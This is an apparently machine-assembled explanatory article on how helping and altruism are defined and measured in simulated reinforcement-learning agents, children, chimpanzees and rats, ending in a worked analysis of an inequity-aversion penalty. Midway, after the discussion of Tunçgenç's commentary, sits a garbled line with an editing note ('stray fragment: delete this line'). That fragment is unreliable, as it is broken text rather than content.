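# Measuring helping in simulated reinforcement learning agents

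## What helping, cost and reward mean in a simulation

Researchers in artificial intelligence and artificial life study helping by putting two or more programs, called agents, into a simulated world and recording whether one agent's actions leave another better off. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to repeat those that earn it more points. The worlds are tiny, often a strip of squares with some food in it. The experimenter can read every quantity in them exactly, but must argue for which quantities should count as help, which should count as the cost of helping, and what either has to do with altruism as biologists, economists or psychologists use the word.

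*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes one of the simplest cases, modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. One agent, the possessor, has the food, and the other, the partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and at every time step high energy drops to low with probability 0.1. The possessor can EAT, which sets its own energy to high, or PASS, which sets the partner's energy to high. Eating is always better for the possessor's own energy, because passing leaves it at risk of a drop, but after some kinds of training it passes the food anyway.

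*The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2024), which compares children with other primates, counts an act as prosocial only if it directly benefits another individual, the actor intended that outcome, and the actor could have done otherwise. In the simulation, the first and third conditions are easy to check because the partner's energy is recorded and EAT was available, but intention is harder. Kopp and colleagues describe an animal sitting high up that lets a piece of fruit fall, which another animal below picks up. They would want to know whether the first animal had noticed the second, whether the second had begged, and whether the fruit was thrown or slipped. Their main evidence for intention is selectivity. For example, one study of gorillas treated dropped food as intentional because the dropping depended on who was around.

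The matching check on the possessor is whether it passes more often when the partner's energy is low. A possessor that passed on every third step regardless would keep the partner fed much of the time, but this would be no evidence that it was responding to the partner. The number of passes alone is also weak evidence of helping, because an untrained possessor that chooses randomly between its two actions passes half the time.

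Measuring benefit and cost requires a baseline, which is what would have happened without the act. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) includes a one-step version of the task with energy on a scale from 0 to 1. (Sanyal's agent plans by fixed rules and does not learn, but the arithmetic is the same.) The possessor starts at 0.55 and the partner at 0.20. If the possessor eats the food, they end at 0.79 and 0.19; if it passes the food, they end at 0.54 and 0.44. Compared with eating, passing has a benefit to the recipient of 0.25 and a cost to the helper of 0.25. Sanyal's own measure of "self-cost" compares the helper's lowest energy with its starting energy, which gives 0.01 for the same pass. Both numbers are correct, but the first is the energy the helper gave up by not eating, and the second is how far its energy fell from where it started. A reader who sees only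 the word "cost" could be wrong by a factor of 25.

### How an agent learns from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a textbook-length survey, sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is the condition of the world, here essentially the two energy levels. An action is something the agent can do in a state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, for instance "PASS if the partner is low and the possessor is high, otherwise EAT", and it may give probabilities instead of a fixed choice. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

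Later rewards usually count for less. The quantity the algorithm tries to increase is the discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, Murphy notes, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start. With γ = 0 the agent takes account of nothing beyond the next reward.

The same observed act of helping can be a gain or a loss for the helper, depending on the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point now to feed a partner, and the partner returns 1.2 points 15 steps later. At γ = 0.99 the repayment is worth about 1.03 points at the time of the gift, which makes helping a small net gain, but at γ = 0.9 it is worth only about 0.25, which makes helping a loss.

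The procedure doesn't require the agent to represent its partner as something with needs. If choosing PASS after a certain pattern of inputs is followed by higher returns, the algorithm makes PASS more likely after that pattern. The agent may develop an internal model of its partner, but the reward total alone is not enough to tell whether it has.

With several agents, the formal setting becomes a Markov game, which consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Because outcomes depend on everyone's actions, one agent can raise or lower another's return. Murphy's survey distinguishes games by how the agents' rewards relate, which determines whether helping can involve a sacrifice. If all agents receive the same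 reward, whatever benefits one benefits the rest, and the helper sacrifices nothing. If rewards always sum to zero, any gain for the recipient is a loss for someone else, and in a two-agent game the helper bears that loss. The games between these, called general-sum games, offer the most scope for studying altruism, because an act may lower the helper's return a little and raise the recipient's a lot.

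An action that helped a partner early in training may be useless to it later, because each agent's environment includes the other agents and changes as they learn. Yoshida and Man's food task avoids this problem because the partner has no actions.

### Environment reward and training reward

"Reward" can mean either environment reward or training reward. Environment reward is what an agent earns for itself from the simulated world, such as points for food eaten. Training reward is the full signal that the learning algorithm maximises, and designers may add terms to it for other agents' outcomes. An agent can therefore lose environment reward by helping while it gains training reward, so a reported "cost" is hard to interpret without knowing which reward it refers to. If the training reward includes the partner's outcome, helping behaviour shows that training worked but is weak evidence of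 anything more.

Yoshida and Man's design shows the gap in numbers. Their agent earns reward by reducing its "drive", a measure of how far its energy is from the desired level. By their formula the possessor's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In one version of the task they add half the partner's drive to the possessor's. This is homeostatic coupling, a design in which a partner's shortfall of energy counts as part of the agent's own shortfall, and the half is the weight on others. Take a possessor with high energy facing a partner with low energy. Passing carries a one-in-ten risk of a drop that would raise the possessor's own drive by 2.94, an expected loss of 0.29. It also cuts the partner's drive by 2.94, of which the possessor gets credit for 1.47. Counted in the possessor's own energy the pass is a loss of 0.29, and counted in the signal that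 training maximises it is a gain of about 1.18. (Sanyal, who uses the same device, denies that it amounts to a bonus for the partner's welfare, so the border between the two rewards is itself in dispute.)

Adding a term to a reward, called reward shaping, is also common outside the study of helping. Engineers use it when the original reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from. The added term can change what the agent learns in unintended ways. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent given a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

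The environment's reward can also encourage helping without an added term. In Yoshida and Man's task, a run ends when either agent has stayed low for ten steps in a row. This can in principle give a wholly self-interested agent a reason to keep its partner alive, because it can't collect any more reward once the run ends. For this reason, Sanyal let the run continue after the partner's death. He warns more generally that prosociality is "easy to trivialize" in synthetic agents, because the reward may already include the other agent's welfare, the list of actions may favour a helping move, or the task may be so simple that it fits almost any interpretation.

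### Helping, sharing and comforting

Developmental psychologists have reasons to distinguish passing food from other ways of benefiting another agent. In *A construct divided*, Dunfield (2014) sorts prosocial behaviour by the problem it responds to. Helping, in a narrow sense, responds to an instrumental need, where someone cannot complete what they are trying to do. Fetching an out-of-reach object is an example. Sharing responds to an unmet material desire, where someone lacks a resource, and comforting responds to emotional distress. In each case, the would-be helper has to recognise that there is a problem, work out its cause, and be motivated to act. If they mistake the cause, the act may not help. Dunfield gives the example of a crying person whose stomach is rumbling. Food will help if the person is crying from hunger, but not if they are too upset to eat.

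The evidence for separating the three behaviours is that in young children they begin at different ages and do not correlate with one another. For example, infants' sensitivity to unfair divisions correlates with how much they share but not with how much they help. Under this scheme, a possessor that gives its food to another agent is sharing, while an agent that opens a door for a trapped one is helping, so a finding about sharing may not apply to helping.

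Tunçgenç (2016), in *A construct divided*, a commentary with the same title as Dunfield's article, doubts that helping, sharing and comforting can be separated so neatly. When a friend loses a wallet, one can join the search, lend money or offer sympathy, all in response to the same event. The objection also applies to the laboratory tests. In the usual out-of-reach task, the experimenter drops something and exclaims "Oops!", so the child sees an unfinished goal and a display of distress together. Children with autism, who can understand goals but often have trouble with empathy, helped less in such tasks than children with other developmental disorders. Tunçgenç takes this as a hint that children help partly in response to the emotional cue, and asks for experiments that vary the cue separately from the goal.

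This seems to me-free reading of the evidence

 [stray fragment: delete this line]

The objection is a stronger criticism of the tests than of the scheme, because problems that occur together may still require different abilities. A simulation could separate these problems, since its designer decides which variables exist, but designers often merge them. Yoshida and Man, and also Sanyal, give each agent a single energy variable, and a shortfall in it represents both hunger and distress. Passing food to such an agent can be called either sharing or comforting, so results from these tasks cannot show how the two differ.

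### Three meanings of altruism

Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness (its survival and reproduction) and raises another's, whatever the motive. The best-known explanation of how natural selection could preserve such behaviour is that a gene for helping can spread if rb > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b the benefit and c the cost. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) adds that relatedness is not enough if relatives also compete with each other, because the recipient's extra offspring then crowd out the helper's other kin.

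Economists look at choices when they study altruism. Akdeniz and van Veelen, for example, use the word to mean a willingness to give up payoffs, or fitness, for another's benefit. A standard test is the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say.

Psychologists usually define altruism by its ultimate goal, which must be another's welfare. On this account, which Orui, Inoue and colleagues (2025) follow in *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a person who benefits others as a means to their own welfare is an egoist, however generous the act. Cost is secondary. Kopp and colleagues observe that an orangutan mother gives up almost nothing when she bridges a gap between trees so that her infant can cross. If her ultimate goal is her infant's welfare, a psychologist could call the act altruistic, but an economist who requires a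 cost could not.

The prisoner's dilemma shows that whether an act is self-interested can depend on whether the players will meet again. Two prisoners in separate cells each stay silent or accuse the other. In Murphy's version, both serve one year if both stay silent and three if both accuse. If only one accuses, he goes free and the other serves five. Whatever the other prisoner does, staying silent adds one or two years to a player's own sentence and takes three or four off the other's. Someone who knows this and stays silent in a single round for the other's sake meets the economic definition. If the same two play repeatedly and each copies the other's previous move, silence can become the self-interested choice, provided another round is likely enough. A record of any one round would look the same whether the player stayed silent for the other's sake or out of self-interest.

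Akdeniz and van Veelen's main argument provides an opposite example. A person known to be incapable of cheating gains trust that others do not. She loses something each time she passes up a chance to cheat, but her commitment to honesty may raise her fitness overall. She may be honest purely for her partner's sake, which would be psychological altruism, and still have a disposition that natural selection favours.

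None of the three definitions fits the simulated possessor well. The possessor has no offspring, so the biological definition does not apply unless the experimenter adds reproduction and selection. The economic definition fits if "payoff" means environment reward, but not if it means training reward, because a perfectly trained agent never gives up any training reward. The third definition depends on final aims. The coupled possessor passes food because this reduces a shortfall that its designers made its own. In a person, that would look like helping to relieve one's own discomfort, which psychologists class as egoism, though the comparison assumes that the agent has aims.

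### What an operational definition leaves out

Experimenters avoid these disagreements by using an operational definition, which specifies the observations that count as an instance of the thing defined. For example, Sanyal's "help rate" is the share of runs in which the possessor makes an effective PASS while the partner's energy is below its set level. This sequence of observable steps counts as one helping event, and anyone with the log of a run can check for it and get the same answer.

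Sanyal's help rate doesn't measure motive or cost, and it counts a pass to a partner close to starvation the same as a pass to one slightly below its set level. Kopp and colleagues deliberately leave out cost and motive because motives are often mixed and researchers tend to confuse immediate effort with a loss of fitness. They also leave out failed attempts, so an agent that carried food across the whole world but ran out of time one step from its partner would score nothing.

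Orui and colleagues, by contrast, include both motive and cost in their definition, which they apply to 45 studies of brain and body responses. They write in one passage that the behaviour "often" involves a tangible cost and in another that it must. For two of the studies they class as "core altruistic", they list the cost as not clearly specified. Motive is even harder to establish, because brain scans can't show a person's final aim. They sort studies by task instead, so that donating to charity generally counts as altruistic and a repeated prisoner's dilemma as borderline or strategic. That is sensible, but it means the motive is assumed from the task rather than observed. An experimenter with simulated agents can at least test one such assumption directly, by deleting the partner's term from the training reward and running the same simulation again.

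## How helping is tested in children and animals

Researchers who study children or animals test helping by changing the situation, because they cannot delete a term from a subject's reward function and rerun the experiment. They remove the recipient's need, offer the helper a reward or make helping harder, and watch whether the helping changes. Several simulated tests copy these experiments. Yoshida and Man's food-passing task follows the capuchin studies, and Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, built a simulated world modelled on an experiment in which toddlers could fetch things for an adult.

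### The out-of-reach task

In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) gave this task to 36 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and to 36 infants aged 18 months. With the chimpanzees, one experimenter pulled a stick out of a second experimenter's hand and left it where the chimpanzee could reach it but the second experimenter could not. With the infants, the object was a pen that the second experimenter had been writing with. Handing the object back within 60 seconds counted as help.

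The experimenters varied whether the person who had lost the object reached for it or only looked at it, and whether the person held up a reward to trade for it (banana for the chimpanzees, a toy cube for the infants). Nine chimpanzees and nine infants faced each of the four combinations, with ten trials per subject. Both species helped more when the person reached, as expected if they wanted the person to succeed. The reward made no detectable difference, although it should have increased helping if they wanted the reward. Of the 18 subjects of each species who saw the person reach, 12 chimpanzees and 16 infants helped at least once.

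Chimpanzees might also just enjoy moving sticks. To check this, the experimenters ran 72 more trials in which they left the stick there with no one present. The chimpanzees picked it up in 39 of these trials but put it back outside in only five.

A second experiment made helping harder. For the chimpanzees, the stick now lay in a raceway 2.5 metres up, and the infants had to clamber over an obstacle made of soft toy snakes. Both species kept helping without being offered a reward. Warneken and colleagues concluded that helping held up when it took more effort, but they had retested only the 18 chimpanzees and 22 infants who had already helped once, and they used a single level of extra effort. Whether the person reached for the object also no longer made a difference. They attributed this to carry-over, since subjects had learned in the first experiment that the person wanted the object.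 A habit of handing things over would produce much the same results, but it would have to depend on a person being there to receive them, because chimpanzees left alone with the raised stick moved it down to the hallway only four times in 36 trials.

In the third experiment, one chimpanzee could help another reach food behind a door by releasing a chain that held the door shut. Only the potential helper could release the chain. In the control condition, the food was behind a different door that neither animal could open, so releasing the chain did not help. Nine chimpanzees took part. When releasing the chain could help, they did so in 67% of the first two trials and 89% of the last two. In the control condition, the rate fell from 56% to 39%. The pairs were unrelated and never swapped roles, and the helpers did not beg for the food afterwards.

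In *With a Little Help from a Friend*, a commentary on these experiments, de Waal (2007) took the irrelevance of reward as a sign that chimpanzees do not weigh gains against losses when they help. He suggested that natural selection may have produced a disposition to help because helping is beneficial on average. If a helper makes no such calculation when it acts, then its willingness to keep helping when this requires a greater sacrifice doesn't show how much it values the recipient.

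### When helping costs a child the prize

The chimpanzees' climb took effort, but they gave up no food. In *Direct cost does not impact on young children’s spontaneous helping behavior*, Nielsen, Gigante and Collier-Baker (2014) tested whether children would help when it meant giving up jellybeans. An experimenter taught each of 45 four-year-olds to use the right tool to push a pod containing two jellybeans out of a box. A second adult then came in, sat down at the box and tried without success to get the pod out for up to 30 seconds, looking at the child now and then but never asking for help.

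Three groups of fifteen children heard different things beforehand. The first group learned that the adult would keep the jellybeans if she got the pod out, but that if she failed, the child would have another turn and could win them. The second group would gain from helping, because the adult said that she disliked jellybeans and would give them to the child. The third group heard nothing about what they would gain or lose by helping. Each child had three chances to help, so a child in the first group who helped every time gave up six jellybeans.

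| Condition | Mean number of times helped, out of 3 | Children who helped all 3 times, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping loses the jellybeans | 2.67 | 12 |
| Nothing said | 2.87 | 13 |
| Helping wins the jellybeans | 2.47 | 12 |

The differences could easily be due to chance, and the only two children who never helped were in the group that would have gained by helping. But nearly every child helped in every condition, so the measure could not detect an effect of cost. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that a bigger prize might have changed the result, that parents were in the room, and that the children may have been following a norm or copying what the first experimenter had shown them. Copying is hard to rule out because the adult wanted the pod in all three conditions. The study had no equivalent of the trials in which Warneken's experimenter merely looked at the stick, so a child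 who just liked working the box would have scored three out of three.

Other evidence suggests that young children do help less readily when helping means giving up something they already own. Nielsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Svetlova, Nichols and Brownell (2010) in which toddlers aged 18 and 30 months were more willing to bring a cold adult her own blanket than to give her theirs.

### Rats that free a trapped cagemate

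The best-known animal test uses a clear plastic tube, called a restrainer, with a door that opens from the outside. In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) shut one rat in the tube and let its cagemate roam the arena around it, once a day for 12 days. Nobody taught the free rats to open the door, and those that learned took about a week. By the end, 23 of 30 were opening it regularly.

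Of 40 rats in the control conditions, only five did so: two of 20 with an empty restrainer, one of eight with a toy rat inside, and two of 12 with an empty restrainer and a free cagemate behind a perforated screen. The screen condition is the most informative because the tested rat had a companion nearby and a door to open, but neither rat was trapped.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues also gave some rats two restrainers, one holding a cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. The rats opened both about equally fast. They ate 3.5 of the chips on average, and the freed cagemate ate the rest. Rats tested without a trapped companion ate nearly all five.

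Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, objected that a rat in this design first opens the door by accident while exploring. They first trained 14 rats to open the door for food, then tested them with the restrainer empty, and then with a cagemate inside. On the first trial with a cagemate, 12 of the 14 opened the door. The rats opened it fastest for food, more slowly for a cagemate, and slowest when the restrainer was empty.

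This ranking puts food well above a cagemate, whereas the earlier experiment put chocolate level with one. Hunger probably explains the difference. Blystad and colleagues restricted the rats' food before the food sessions but not before the cagemate sessions, so they compared a hungry rat's interest in food with a fed rat's interest in its companion. The rats in the 2011 experiment were not hungry. A cagemate's value relative to food therefore depends on when the rat last ate. The comparison with the empty restrainer is more reliable, though the difference was no longer statistically significant on the second cagemate day.

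### Empathy, company or the tube itself

Opening the door ends the cagemate's confinement, but it also gives the free rat a companion. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tried to isolate the first effect by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate compartment. Nine rats kept opening the door for weeks, and stopped when the restrainer was empty. However, all nine had first learned the task in the ordinary arena, where opening the door did bring contact. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Silberberg and colleagues in which rats without this history did not keep opening the door when the freed animal ended up farther away.

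More recent evidence favours the other side, though it comes from few animals. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (2026), the freed rat escaped behind a clear, perforated divider. Five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate, and four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. The divider prevented play, but the two rats could still see each other, so they still had some company.

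Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) tested the emotional explanation more directly in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* by giving free rats midazolam, which reduces anxiety. The treated rats freed cagemates less often than undrugged rats but still opened the restrainer for chocolate, so the drug had not stopped them from learning or working the door. This fits the idea that a free rat must feel some of the trapped rat's distress before it will act, but it also fits the idea that the drug dulls interest in other rats, since chocolate involves no social contact. Even if shared distress does drive the behaviour, the rat may be acting to end its own distress and not its cagemate's. This possibility, which psychologists would call egoism, is conceded in the 2011 paper.

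Nugroho and colleagues challenged the assumption, shared by both emotional accounts, that the trapped rat is distressed. They locked eight rats in the tube for most of each training session and let another eight explore it freely. In a final session with the tube open, the previously trapped rats spent about 18% of their time inside it, compared with 38% for the others and 6.6% expected by chance. They argue that an animal that had found the tube frightening would stay out of it. In an earlier experiment by Hachiga and colleagues (2020), rats learned to press a lever to get back into a tube that had held them for ten minutes.

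The evidence is less one-sided than Nugroho and colleagues conclude. In their companion experiment, hamsters that had never been confined were inside the tube in about 44 of 120 photographs, but hamsters that had been locked in were there in only eight, slightly below chance. They suggest boredom as the reason, but mild distress would explain the drop equally well. A tube that an animal can leave is also different from one that it cannot. Still, anyone who says that the free rat responds to distress now has to show that there was distress.

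Too much distress seems to prevent help. Nugroho and colleagues quote a report by Kalamari and colleagues, who at first used a cylinder so small that the trapped rats struggled and soiled themselves. The free rats avoided the cylinder and never pressed the lever that would have opened it. Similarly, in the 2016 experiments, the rats with the strongest stress-hormone response to a trapped cagemate later helped least.

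Habit complicates matters further. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, took eight rats that were good at freeing others and tested them with an empty box for 12 more days. They went on opening it as often as before. Rats whose first sessions were with an empty box seldom opened it. Silva and colleagues infer that the trapped rat prompts the learning, after which the behaviour can run without anyone to free. (The 2011 rats did eventually stop opening an empty restrainer, but their empty phase lasted about four weeks.)

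Reviewers still disagree about why rats free trapped cagemates. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* finds social contact an unlikely explanation, partly because rats in a related task with water freed their partners only when the partners were stressed. *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a 2026 review, treats it as an open question whether rats act from empathy or a selfish desire for company. The control conditions establish that a trapped cagemate leads rats to learn a behavior they rarely learn otherwise, but not what makes that behavior rewarding.

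### Measuring how strong a motive is

Opening speed shows which of two outcomes an animal prefers, but not how much it would give up for either. To measure that, experimenters make an outcome progressively harder to get until the animal stops trying. Mao and colleagues describe three standard methods, all developed with animals working for their own rewards.

In a progressive ratio schedule, each successive reward requires more responses than the last, for instance 2 lever presses, then 4, 8, 16 and 32. The last requirement the animal completes is its break point, and a higher break point indicates a stronger motive. A rat that makes 16 presses for a pellet but gives up before reaching 32 has a break point of 16.

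The second method uses a T-shaped maze with a small reward in one arm and a large one in the other. Once the animal knows where each reward is, the experimenter puts a barrier in the arm with the large reward. The experimenter then measures the animal's motivation by how often it climbs the barrier instead of taking the small reward.

Effort discounting combines the two. Each time the animal chooses the large reward, the experimenter shrinks that reward or makes the barrier harder to cross, until the animal switches to the small reward. Suppose a rat can have two pellets without climbing or four if it climbs. If it becomes indifferent when the four are reduced to three, one extra pellet roughly makes up for the effort of the climb.

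None of the restrainer experiments above increased, step by step, what the helper had to give up to open the door. The nearest equivalent is an experiment by Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020), summarised in *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025). Rats could press either of two levers for a sugar pellet, but one lever also gave a neighbouring rat an electric shock. The rats shifted towards the harmless lever. This avoidance weakened when the harmful lever gave three pellets and the harmless one still gave one, so that sparing the neighbour meant giving up two pellets instead of none. The two conditions provide two points on a cost curve, which plots the amount of helping against what the helper gives up, and the curve slopes downwards.

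### Effort for oneself and for others

With people, an experimenter can make the same offer to the same person twice, once for their own benefit and once for someone else's. Studies that do this with physical effort generally find that people will work for others, but less readily than for themselves. Vogel, Priestley and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments*, tested 510 people in three samples while they watched a nature documentary. Occasionally an offer appeared on screen, showing how many credits they could win and the chance of winning them. They could ignore the offer and keep watching, or accept it and lose sight of the film for a few seconds while pressing a button or squeezing a grip at half or more of their maximum effort.

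In some blocks the credits went to the participant, and in others to another person. Participants acted anonymously, which removed most of the motive to earn a favour or a good reputation. In the first sample, of 237 people, participants accepted 46% of the offers that benefited the other person. The odds of accepting (the chance of accepting divided by the chance of declining) were about one seventh of the odds for offers that benefited the participant.

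Vogel and colleagues were mainly interested in opportunity cost, the value of what one passes up by acting. They made good offers common in "rich" blocks and rare in "poor" ones. People were more likely to take a given offer in a poor block than in a rich one, and the difference was larger when the credits went to someone else.

The helper's sacrifice, a few seconds of film and some button pressing, was the same in rich and poor blocks, so this result doesn't quite show how helping changes as the sacrifice grows. The blocks differed in the standard against which people judged an offer. Each block had a single recipient, so in a rich block played for another person, the better offers still to come were for that person too. A rate of helping measured in one setting may therefore not carry over to another, even for the same person making the same sacrifice.

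### Controls before an act counts as help

The basic control removes only the recipient's need. Warneken's experimenter stayed in place but did not reach, and the second chimpanzee was still present but wanted to go through a different door. An empty restrainer is a weaker control because it removes the companion along with the need. A toy rat tests only for interest in a novel object, so the rat experiments also needed a control in which the cagemate was present but free, behind a screen.

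A failure to help means little unless the subject can perform the act and knows its effect. Warneken and colleagues put banana in the raceway to confirm that the chimpanzees would climb for it, and they had the infants cross the obstacle for a toy. Charron and colleagues recommend training rodents on the lever or door before the test. However, training can also affect how much they help. Blystad and colleagues cite work by Sato and colleagues (2015) in which rats that had learned to open a door for food later helped less than rats that had learned by freeing a soaked cagemate. Silva's results suggest ending with a block of trials in which there is no one to help, long enough for a habit to fade.

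The experimenter also has to rule out ways the helper could gain from helping. Warneken's chimpanzees did not beg, which ruled out one such gain, but the experimenters still had to choose unrelated pairs and keep the roles fixed. Vogel and colleagues relied on anonymity. Contact with the recipient is another possible gain, and it is harder to remove, as the arguments over separated arenas show.

The choice of animals can also skew results. In the 2011 experiment, all six female rats learned to free their cagemates, but a third of the males did not. Yet Charron and colleagues cite a review in which only 15% of rodent studies had examined both sexes. Strain, familiarity and housing also affect how often rodents help, so Charron and colleagues advise researchers to report all of these.

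Finally, researchers also need evidence that the recipient needs help and that the helper is aware of it. *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice* recommends pairing any release test with a separate test of whether the animal can recognise distress, and recording what the animal does after the door opens. In that study, mice lacking part of a receptor for the brain chemical acetylcholine opened the door to a trapped cagemate, which would have counted as helping if only door openings were scored, but then showed aggression or complete disinterest towards the cagemate.

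## An experiment on helping as the cost rises

Mao and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, raised the cost of helping step by step in a simulation and counted how often one agent still helped another. They wanted a way to tell whether an agent does the right thing for the right reason. Their example is someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the organisers send the date to work elsewhere or lengthen the shifts, this person should soon stop turning up. Someone who wants to help the community should carry on for longer, but should also stop if volunteering becomes too demanding.

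### A tall agent and a short agent

The simulated world is a small field where red and yellow fruit grow on trees and shrubs. The tall agent can pick fruit from both kinds of plant and digest both colours, but all fruit looks red to it. The short agent can see the colours, but it can digest only yellow fruit and can reach only the shrubs. Trees and shrubs look alike to it, so it doesn't know which fruit is out of reach. Its attempts to grasp fruit on a shrub succeed only 30% of the time.

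The tall agent can feed itself without contact with the short agent. The short agent often needs help, but it can signal this only by repeatedly trying to pick the fruit it wants. Each agent sees an area of 11 by 11 cells, which extends nine cells ahead, one behind and five to either side.

Mao and colleagues count a helping event when the short agent tries and fails to grasp a yellow fruit, the tall agent then picks the fruit and drops it, and the short agent picks it up and eats it. This rule excludes cases where the tall agent brings yellow fruit before the short agent has reached for any. It also counts in full help that the short agent hardly needed, because after missing a fruit on a shrub, the short agent would get it within three more attempts about two-thirds of the time.

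### How a desert makes helping costly

Mao and colleagues made helping more demanding by separating the two colours of fruit. At desert size 0, red and yellow fruit grow side by side. At larger sizes, yellow fruit grows only at the top of the map and red only at the bottom, with a barren strip, the desert, between them. The tall agent can't eat while crossing the desert, so it goes longer without food when the desert is wider. The desert serves the same purpose as the barrier that experimenters put in a rat's maze.

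The agents trained with deserts of size 0 and every odd size from 1 to 15. The test used even sizes from 0 to 20. Of the eleven test sizes, only 0 had occurred in training, seven lay between training sizes, and three (16, 18 and 20) were larger than any used in training. The seven in between are not very demanding, because a desert of size 8 is hardly new to an agent that has practised with 7 and 9.

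Learning was switched off during the test, so the connection strengths in the agents' neural networks stayed fixed. The agents could still adjust to a new desert because their networks are recurrent, meaning that each network feeds part of its internal activity back into itself at the next step, which gives it a memory. Suppose the tall agent sets out across a desert too wide to see over. Its memory changes with every barren step, and its choice of action depends on both that memory and its current view, so it may turn back after ten steps where it would have kept going after two. Training on many desert sizes, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning, teaches the network to use its memory in this way.

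Mao and colleagues therefore treat a change in the tall agent's behaviour at test as a choice that takes a new cost into account. A simpler reading is that the agent learned in training how much reward helping brings at each width, and applies this at test with some interpolation. The behaviour would look the same under both readings, at least up to size 15.

A wider desert also may not reduce the tall agent's reward much. The tall agent digests both colours, so it could cross once, settle among the yellow fruit, and help the short agent there, spending only the time it takes to pick and drop fruit. It would need to cross repeatedly only if it had a reason to keep going back to the red fruit, for instance because the yellow patch can't feed both agents. Whether the patch can feed both depends on how quickly fruit grows back, which Mao and colleagues do not report. They also do not convert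 desert size into fruit lost, so the horizontal axis of their cost curve shows distance rather than the environment reward the tall agent gives up by helping.

The desert also changes what the agents know. In the mixed field, the tall agent has to watch the short agent to find out which fruit it can digest. With a desert, all the fruit at the top of the map is yellow, so the tall agent can tell from location alone. But if the desert sizes are in cells, a tall agent among the red fruit can't see across a desert wider than nine cells, so it can't see the short agent failing to pick anything. A fall in helping at the larger sizes could mean that the trip was too long or that the tall agent had no sign that anyone needed help.

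### A penalty for getting ahead

The short agents trained only on the fruit they ate. For the tall agents, Mao and colleagues added a term to the training reward that economists call inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt proposed it in 1999 to model people who dislike unequal outcomes. In their model, a person loses some utility for having less than others, in proportion to a number α, and some for having more, in proportion to a number β. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this into a reward for learning agents, and described the two parts as simple models of envy and guilt. Mao and colleagues kept only the guilt part:

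r′_tall(t) = r_tall(t) − β · max(r̃_tall(t) − r̃_short(t), 0)

Here r_tall(t) is what the tall agent earns from eating at step t, and r′_tall(t) is its training reward. The quantities with a tilde are running totals of recent meals:

r̃(t) = 0.975 · r̃(t−1) + r(t)

The running totals are necessary because two agents seldom eat at the same moment, so their rewards at a single step are a poor measure of which one is better fed. A meal counts in full when the agent eats it, and its contribution then shrinks by 2.5% per step, to about half after 27 steps.

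While the tall agent is ahead, its training reward is r_tall − βr̃_tall + βr̃_short, where r̃ reflects an agent's recent meals and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty falls by the same amount whether the short agent eats one more fruit or the tall agent eats one fewer. If neither agent eats, there is no penalty.

There is evidence for both responses. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms and let one press a button that gave apples to the other. Agents with the guilt term pressed it significantly more often than ordinary learners, even in a version where the apples came out of their own supply. However, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) used the same kind of penalty in Clean Up, a game where agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. With a strong penalty on being ahead, the agents removed the inequality without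 benefiting anyone, because they stopped eating and the group harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs.

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to reward the agent directly for others' gains, since it can't increase that reward simply by going hungry. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines such a reward with the fairness term and credits the altruistic part with getting agents to contribute to a public good.

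### What one fruit costs the tall agent

The size of the penalty matters as well as its form. Suppose the tall agent is already ahead and eats a fruit worth 1 point. Its running total goes up by 1, then by 0.975 of that at the next step, then by 0.975², and so on. The agent pays β times this amount at every step for as long as it stays ahead. The sum is

β(1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + …) = β / (1 − 0.975) = 40β

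so a fruit that brings in 1 point can cost up to 40β points in penalties.

| Tall agent | β | Total penalty for one fruit eaten while ahead | Net value of the fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | up to 30 | down to −29 |
| B | 0.50 | up to 20 | down to −19 |
| C | 0.25 | up to 10 | down to −9 |

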